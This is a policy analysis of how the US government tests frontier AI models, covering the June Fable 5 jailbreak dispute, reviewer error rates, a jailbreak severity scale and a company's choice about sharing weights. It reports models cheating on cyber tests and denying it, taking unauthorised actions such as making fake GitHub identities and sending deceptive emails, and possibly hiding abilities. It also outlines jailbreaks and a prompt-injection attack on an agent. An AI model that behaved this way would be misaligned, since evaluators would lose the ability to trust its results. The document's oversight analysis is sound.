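| --- | --- |
| NSA | Helps build the classified cyber benchmarks; its director decides which models are covered and when developers may see the assessments |
| Treasury and CISA | Build the benchmarks and the voluntary framework with the NSA |
| CAISI | Tests models under its own agreements with companies |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Brings CAISI together with specialists from other agencies |
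| White House offices | Help to manage CAISI and take part in decisions to restrict models |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that if the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold, there are no outside experts to catch mistakes. The director also controls who sees the assessments, which makes the problem worse because a developer that never sees its own results can't point out an error in them.

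The White House has been getting more involved in CAISI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An October plan described in the same article would move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the new Super Intelligence Force, led by intelligence director Jay Clayton, includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

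A White House official said the move would bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people making decisions. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Both could happen, because testers who work near decision-makers are more likely to be heard but also come under more pressure to give convenient answers.

### The June jailbreak

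The export controls on Anthropic's models show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether officials judged a technical finding well. The two sides agree that Amazon's researchers found prompts that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

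Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. It says many weaker models also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models it names could reproduce the exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Kimi comes from a Chinese developer, so controls on Anthropic couldn't keep that ability from Chinese intelligence.

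These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 was no more useful than the other models, because Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts each model needed. A model that finds a flaw in one of every 20 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once in 60 attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but it is much less useful to an attacker than a model that finds it on the first try. The task also gets easier if the tester already knows which part of the code contains the flaw.

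The tests also don't show how far Amazon's technique could have gone. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to its Mythos models. According to the company, it got past only a safety margin, meaning requests that are probably harmless but are blocked as a precaution. These claims are plausible, but outsiders would need Amazon's report and an unpatched copy of Fable 5 to check them.

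Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report as an outside specialist and told Axios that the official reaction "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending software normally ask. Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she isn't a randomly selected reviewer, but she gave her opinion under her own name and explained it.

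Officials have published no technical evidence of their own. The government's case would be considerably stronger if the NSA tested Amazon's technique before Commerce sent its letter, but no public account confirms that it did. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", but that complaint is about the company's attitude and provides no evidence about the jailbreak.

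The government may have had better reasons that it kept secret. It reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used this jailbreak, though Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. An administration official told Axios that reviewing models at Mythos's level before release would let the government strengthen its own defences first. On that view, even a small flaw in the safeguards is worrying because the model is so capable.

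CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This suggests that the Commerce Department's own experts thought well of the safeguards over which Commerce had restricted the model. It doesn't prove that Amazon's finding was harmless, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a hole.

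Those experts seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on its abilities. According to Transformer, Politico's list of officials who weighed in includes Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross, the head of BIS and three White House aides, but nobody from CAISI or the NSA. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the letter had gone out.

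Anthropic has the better evidence on how dangerous Amazon's examples were. It named the models it used, so anyone with the report could repeat its tests. But whether the controls were justified also depends on intelligence that only the government has seen.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Officials who can't judge a finding may treat a minor jailbreak as an emergency or approve a dangerous model. Serious jailbreaks are probably much rarer than minor ones, so false alarms would be common even with a fairly good reviewer.

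Suppose officials receive 100 reports of jailbreaks, of which five are serious. The table compares two hypothetical teams of reviewers.

| | Less skilled team | More skilled team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of serious jailbreaks it recognises | 80 percent | 95 percent |
| Share of minor jailbreaks it wrongly calls serious | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| Serious jailbreaks found, on average | 4 | 4.75 |
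| False alarms, on average | 19 | 4.75 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 17 percent | 50 percent |

The less skilled team misses a serious jailbreak and raises 19 false alarms. If each alarm leads to a shutdown, companies and their customers will soon stop trusting the process. Researchers might also hesitate to report small flaws if a report could take a product offline worldwide.

Stricter rules for raising an alarm would reduce shutdowns but let through more of the serious jailbreaks. Only better judgement reduces both kinds of error. When officials are unsure, they will probably favour restriction, because the public would blame them more readily for an attack than for a delay.

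Officials can also miss a dangerous model because its test results are misleading. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score well without showing that it can hack anything. A capable model can also score badly because the question is faulty or the evaluators haven't given it suitable tools.

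Evaluators therefore have to examine what the model did as well as its score. IFP notes that this can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning and trying different software set-ups to find the one in which it performs best. An office with 43 people or fewer has to choose which models to examine this closely.

### Dependence on company staff

Companies can supply much of the expertise and computing power that the government lacks, as Anthropic promised to do after the June dispute. A model's developers usually know best how to bring out its abilities, and an evaluator without that knowledge could underestimate what a criminal might eventually do with the model.

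But the company has a large financial interest in the result. Its engineers might sincerely recommend settings that make the model look safer, or dismiss a worrying answer as a quirk of the test. An evaluator who needs their help to run the next test may not want to argue. If the tests also run on the company's machines, the company could limit how many attempts the evaluators can make.

The US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem. It lets Boeing employees do some of the work of certifying Boeing's own aircraft, partly because the company has more specialists. The regulator approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding its new flight control system, and two crashes involving that system killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress then tightened supervision of the Boeing employees who do this work but didn't end the practice, since the regulator couldn't easily have replaced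 them.

An AI testing office can take a similar approach. Company engineers can help set up the model and its tools, while government staff choose the final tests, keep them secret and grade the answers. The test report should record what the engineers did. If CAISI and the engineers disagree about a result, officials should see both explanations.

The government also relied on companies to find the problem. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to its models and develops competing ones. Amazon's finding was real, but officials who can't repeat such a test have no good way to tell an urgent warning from an exaggerated one.

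### What government testers know

Companies also lack some of the knowledge needed to judge their models. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret, so a company's staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about it is accurate. In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, announced a filter for separating dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Anthropic built the filter using signs of dangerous conversations supplied by the agency's specialists. In early tests, it classified about 96 percent of conversations correctly.

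The NSA knows which weaknesses foreign hackers look for and how they move through a defended network. It can also test a model against the government's classified systems, as it reportedly did with Mythos. The TRAINS Taskforce gives CAISI access to some of this knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Pentagon, the Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The government could therefore bring more expertise to a test than CAISI's small headcount suggests.

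CAISI has also corrected a company's judgment of its own product. In the summer of 2025 its researchers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two software vulnerabilities that OpenAI's engineers first thought nobody could exploit. CAISI then combined them with an attack that feeds the AI agent malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and described it publicly that September.

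Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same product's protections against biological misuse, along with those of GPT-5. Between May and September 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies and training its filters further. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations by encoding them. The company redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking just that method.

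OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer, which favours a stronger CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws confidentially, so the missing credits don't prove that it found nothing. But they are consistent with the difference in staff and money between the two institutes.

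### Models that officials never see

Even skilled evaluators can't judge a model they don't know about. *Under the Radar*, a report from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, warns that companies use their best models internally before telling outsiders about them. It estimates that these internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. For example, OpenAI released its o3 model four months after announcing it.

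Executive Order 14409's early access period applies to models a developer plans to release. The order also lets developers and officials work together to decide whether a model under development is covered, but the America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether this involves any testing. A company could keep a powerful model for its own researchers and never release it. The June export controls had a similar gap because they named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some reports suggest a successor to Mythos finished training later that month without any controls.

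Companies sometimes volunteer information that the rules don't require. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI told the NSA about the encryption research they had done with unreleased models. But officials can't tell whether companies have left anything out.

The America First Policy Institute offers three remedies: include internal models in the voluntary framework, require companies to hand them over for testing, or have companies report regularly on the models' abilities. Regular reports seem the best place to start. They could give benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to internal models, and would reveal far less than access to the models would. Officials could then ask to test a model whose scores had jumped. Officials would still have to trust the company's figures, so the reports would work better with occasional checks.

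### Hiring and secondments

The executive order directs the government's personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into federal agencies, mostly for two years. These recruits could help agencies fix the flaws that AI models find. They are less likely to give agencies the expertise to judge the models themselves, because many are early in their careers and securing a network takes different skills from testing a frontier model.

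Secondments can bring in experienced people faster. A federal programme lets universities, nonprofits and some research centres lend staff to agencies, and other agencies can lend CAISI their own specialists. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites experts to apply as guest researchers. IFP considers these loans useful but piecemeal, and doubts they would be enough for even a limited version of CAISI. People with recent frontier experience mostly come from the companies CAISI tests, and Burns's removal shows that this background can count against them. Barring evaluators from working on their former employer's models would deal with the conflict of interest more fairly than refusing to hire them.

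Better funding would help CAISI employ its own experts. IFP estimates that a limited CAISI needs $26 million a year, and one able to carry out all its assigned work needs $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a firm legal basis and $20 million, enough for about 57 people at IFP's cost estimate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals for a Commerce Department regulator with power to block models. Such a regulator would need far more expert staff than CAISI has.

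### Outside evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's tests. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take up part of a 30-day review and add another place where a company's secrets could leak, but it could catch errors that the NSA would miss on its own.

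The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. Auditors could examine internal models more closely than officials do. But a developer that picks and pays its auditor can favour a lenient one, and few firms have the skills for the work. Officials should at least approve the auditors and see their full reports.

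### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

1. **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
2. **Breadth.** How many different offensive tasks does it work for?
3. **Ease of weaponisation.** How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
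4. **Discoverability.** How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

A shared scale would have given both sides in June the same questions to answer. It also shows which facts were missing, such as whether Amazon's technique worked for other tasks. But the result depends heavily on how the four scores are combined. If each criterion is scored from 1 to 4, Amazon's technique might get 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, and 4 for both ease and discoverability, since it reportedly involved fairly simple requests. The average is 2.75, slightly above the middle of the scale, even though the jailbreak offered attackers almost nothing new. Multiplying the scores gives 32 out of a possible 256, which seems closer to the real danger, because an easy jailbreak should count as urgent only if it also unlocks something harmful.

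Capability gain measures a model against whatever else is available, so the same jailbreak would score lower as other models improve, even though hospitals would be no safer from it. Each company could also excuse its own model by pointing to its competitors'. Officials should therefore consider the absolute harm a jailbreak makes possible as well as the gain over existing tools.

The companies drafting the scale have an interest in low scores for their own models, so the government needs to be able to check those scores. CAISI could keep a standard set of older models ready and run the tasks from each reported jailbreak on them, recording how many attempts each model needed. This would take far less time than a full evaluation, and officials could have the results before deciding whether to take a model offline.

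## Weighing disclosure: a worked decision

Suppose an AI company has finished a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA asks for a copy of the weights to keep on a classified network for 30 days before launch. The company would rather host a version with reduced safeguards on its own servers and let the NSA query it. The company is invented, and every figure in its calculations is illustrative.

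### The calculation

Theft of the weights would cost the company $10 billion. A transferred copy adds a 0.5 percent chance of theft, and query access adds 0.02 percent. The expected losses are therefore $50 million for the copy and $2 million for query access, so the copy has to bring at least $48 million more benefit than query access.

The most valuable benefit might be a lower risk of restrictions. An 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's would cost this company $1.8 billion, or $100 million a day. With query access, the chance of a shutdown is 10 percent. If giving the copy cut that to 7 percent, the company would save an average of $54 million (3 percent of $1.8 billion). This would reverse the answer, making the copy a better choice than query access by $6 million.

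In general, the copy's advantage over query access is

*S* × *r* − *L* × *d*

where *S* is the cost of a shutdown, *r* is the amount by which the copy reduces its probability, *L* is the cost of a theft, and *d* is the extra probability of theft. The table changes one number at a time.

| Number | Starting value | Copy's advantage if halved | Copy's advantage if doubled | Value at which the answer flips |
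| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of theft | $10 billion | +$30 million | −$42 million | $11.25 billion |
| Chance of theft with a copy | 0.5% | +$31 million | −$44 million | 0.56% |
| Chance of theft with queries | 0.02% | +$5 million | +$8 million | None |
| Cost of a shutdown | $1.8 billion | −$21 million | +$60 million | $1.6 billion |
| Reduction in the chance of a shutdown | 3 points | −$21 million | +$60 million | 2.67 points |

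The risk from queries hardly affects the result. Changing any of the other four numbers by about an eighth is enough to reverse it, but the company doesn't know them equally well. Its finance staff can make a fair estimate of a day's lost sales. The result depends mainly on two less certain numbers, the chance of theft and the copy's effect on the chance of a shutdown. The estimated chance of theft could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At 0.05 percent, the copy is $51 million better than queries, and at 5 percent it is $444 million worse. The copy might not reduce the chance of a shutdown at all, which would make it $48 million worse than queries, or it might even increase that chance.

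Installing the copy on a classified network would also cancel a $6 million advantage if it delayed the launch by three days, at a cost of $2 million a day.

### What a theft or a shutdown would cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of a $10 billion loss would have to be lost business. The $10 billion figure may be too high. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if models need much more computation to run, a thief who wants to serve customers on a large scale still has to pay most of the total cost. If theft would cost the company only $1 billion, sharing the copy comes out ahead by about $49 million. But an intelligence service that wants to break into a few hundred networks doesn't need to run the model on that scale, so high running costs do less to protect hospitals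 from break-ins than to protect the company's sales.

Expected loss also treats a small chance of ruin the same as a larger chance of a smaller loss if the two have the same average. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) describes expected loss as standard practice in security economics, but as only a lower bound on the cost to an organisation with ordinary risk preferences. A common correction values each outcome by the logarithm of the company's total worth, which gives extra weight to very large losses. For a company worth $20 billion, this correction makes the copy about $10 million worse than query access, with the other numbers unchanged.

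A full shutdown may not be the most likely restriction. If a 13-day limited launch like OpenAI's cost the company $20 million a day, the total would be $260 million, and the copy would have to reduce the probability of such a launch by more than 18 percentage points to be worthwhile.

But a shutdown could cost more than 18 days of sales. Five U.S. senators (2026) warned the administration in August that customers may avoid building American models into critical work if access can end without notice.

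### Why the probabilities are poorly known

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the company has no historical rate from which to estimate the risk. To show with 95 percent confidence that a transfer carries at most a 0.5 percent chance of theft, agencies would need about 600 transfers in a row without a theft, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. That would take 50 years at one transfer a month, and it assumes that every theft would be detected.

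The evidence on restrictions is no better. Anthropic and OpenAI had both shown officials their models before the restrictions of June 2026, and neither is known to have handed over a copy for evaluation, so we can't compare a company that gave a copy with one that allowed only queries that year. Even in a proper experiment, detecting a fall in the chance of restrictions from 10 to 7 percent would take about 1,350 launches with a copy and another 1,350 without, by the usual statistical standards.

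VandeHei's claim about secret restrictions suggests that 10 percent could be too low. If the true figure were 20 percent and a copy cut it by the same proportion, to 14 percent, the saving would double to $108 million. But the claim doesn't include how much access the developers of the restricted models had given.

Fuller access could plausibly help in one way. Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce false positives, in which evaluators overestimate a model's dangerous abilities, as well as false negatives. Officials who understand models better should restrict fewer harmless ones. But they should also find more real dangers, so a company whose model is dangerous may face restrictions sooner. Neither effect would have helped Anthropic much in June, when officials were reacting to a jailbreak in a released product and to a dispute over customers.

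The company should therefore count the $54 million as zero until officials offer something specific in return for the copy, such as written notice of any problem and a few days to fix it.

### Costs that fall on the public

The company's $10 billion covers only its own losses, not the harm to others if criminals used the stolen model. If that harm came to $20 billion, the copy's extra 0.48 percentage points of theft risk would impose an expected cost of $96 million on the public, twice the company's own extra expected loss.

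The calculation also leaves out the harm from a danger that nobody finds before launch. Suppose a hidden ability in the released model would cause the same $20 billion of harm. The copy is worthwhile for the public if it cuts the chance of missing that ability by more than 0.48 percentage points. Because the two harms are equal, their size cancels out and only the probabilities matter. An agency could reasonably believe that a copy would do that, especially if it suspects the model of hiding abilities. A company that looks only at its own losses would give too little weight to both this argument and the harm from theft.

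Testing can hurt outsiders too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safety classifiers. A copy on a classified network with no internet connection couldn't have done this. That favours the NSA, though the company can also disconnect its own test machines.

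A shutdown also harms customers and may harm American influence. The senators note that one Chinese AI developer's share price roughly doubled after the June controls, but share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched. Their broader worry that unpredictable access will push some buyers towards Chinese models is more convincing.

### Four possible answers

The company can also refuse outright or offer on-site weight access. The table gives invented probabilities for all four answers. In the last column, the assumed chance of a shutdown is 10 percent whatever access the company gives.

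| Answer | Added chance of theft | Chance of a shutdown | Expected loss | Expected loss if access makes no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 0 | 12% | $216 million | $180 million |
| Query access | 0.02% | 10% | $182 million | $182 million |
| On-site weight access | 0.1% | 8.5% | $163 million | $190 million |
| Transferred copy | 0.5% | 7% | $176 million | $230 million |

If access affects the chance of a shutdown, on-site access is the cheapest option in this example. It costs less than providing a copy as long as it brings that chance below about 9.2 percent. If access makes no difference, refusing is cheapest, but by only $2 million. Refusing stops being cheaper than query access once it raises the chance of a shutdown by about 0.1 percentage points. To refuse on cost grounds, a company would have to be very sure that officials won't hold the refusal against it.

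The company's best argument for refusing is legal. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits for new models without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But this protects the company less than it seems to, because the June controls relied on export law instead.

For the public, a refusal leaves one less place where somebody could steal a powerful hacking tool, and it denies officials a power they could abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to a new model before an election. This hypothetical concerns the choice of trusted partners more than testing. But Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators without early access can't find a danger before release. That is a serious drawback of refusing when a model is this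 good at hacking.

Query access suits the company because it can start almost at once and end at any time. It also serves the public well, since the main concern about this model is what hackers could do with it, and officials can learn much of that by querying it with safeguards reduced. They could then warn hospitals and power companies before the launch. The main weakness of query access is that a model might hide what it can do.

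On-site access deals with that weakness while the weights stay in the company's building. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes two precautions: clean rooms, which are isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and clean teams, whose members see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. An agency could adapt the clean team by keeping staff who examine the weights out of decisions about which AI products it buys. The public gets a more thorough test, and the company may avoid a restriction based on a mistake. However, the company must use staff time for escorts and security, and officials must work in a place it controls, where they may worry about its influence.

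With a copy, the NSA could test the model on replicas of military networks without revealing the networks' weaknesses to the company or depending on its engineers or machines. The public would benefit if the agency then repaired those weaknesses. Encryption and a deletion date would limit the risk of theft, but the company has little reason to expect the $54 million saving without a written promise of notice before any restriction.

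On these numbers, the company should offer officials query access immediately, and on-site access if they have a question they can't answer through queries. It should consider providing a copy only for a specific test that needs the classified network.

### Smaller developers

A smaller developer may have to make this choice without having seen the rules. Semafor warned before the August briefing that companies left out could face a complicated decision about whether to join. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room. A month later, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration was still generally leaving smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. A company that hasn't seen the framework's confidentiality terms has even less basis to estimate the risk of theft, and it can't tell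 what it would get in return for access.

The result can also differ for a small company. Suppose theft would cost it $1 billion and a shutdown $100 million, because it has one valuable model and few customers so far. With the same probabilities as before, a copy has an expected saving of $3 million and an expected cost of $4.8 million. If the company also had to spend $3 million on secure equipment and lawyers with security clearances, a minor expense for a large developer, that alone would cancel the saving.

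Many small developers will never face this choice, because the framework reportedly covers only closed, state-of-the-art models. Nolan notes that this could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from both left and right, warned President Trump that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench their models. Customers might come to prefer models that seem to have government approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects a similar effect, because voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards that everyone has to meet. A hospital's lawyers, for example, might then ask why it had bought a model that the government hadn't reviewed.

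These are predictions, and no public data show that customers have switched for this reason. Still, the government could easily reduce the problem by publishing the framework's unclassified terms and keeping only the benchmarks secret. According to The Information, it refused in October despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before.

### Warning signs during the review

The company should decide before the review starts what would make it change its mind. One reason would be a growing request. If officials first asked to test the model's hacking ability and now want training data or a second model, the company should ask what they hope to find out. Another reason would be a shift from testing the model to choosing its customers, as happened with GPT-5.6, because a company that agreed to a test hasn't necessarily agreed to let officials choose who can use the model.

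Officials may also ask for changes to the model without citing a law or describing the fault in writing. The five senators asked the administration what legal authority it relies on for such requests, including informal ones. The company should ask the same question at once, because an unexplained demand could be the start of a restriction.

Security problems are more urgent. Suppose the company has handed over a copy for a 30-day review, and on day 10 an account that isn't on the agreed list appears in the access log. The company raises its estimate of the chance of theft over a full 30 days from 0.5 to 2 percent. With two-thirds of the period left, the remaining expected loss is about $133 million. Withdrawing might annoy officials, but even if it raised the chance of a shutdown from 7 to 12 percent, that would add $90 million in expected losses, so the company should ask for the copy back.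 Without the strange account, the remaining expected loss would be about $33 million, and the company should let the review finish.

If the model's scores vary oddly between similar tests, or its written reasoning suggests that it is failing on purpose, the company should offer on-site access or postpone the launch, regardless of what it first agreed to.

How much the company can take back depends on what it gave.

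| Access given | What the company can stop | What officials keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | All new prompts, within minutes | The answers, the scores and any jailbreaks they found |
| On-site weight access | Entry to the room and use of the machine | Approved notes and whatever the evaluators remember |
| Encrypted copy with a company-held key | The next start of the model | Its past answers and a file they can't easily read |
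| Ordinary copy | Nothing, unless the agency cooperates | The weights, until the agency deletes every copy |

The company can also withdraw the engineers and computing power it has lent, and decline to share its next model. Until the launch, it can respond to the testers' findings by delaying the release, limiting it to a few customers or strengthening the safeguards.
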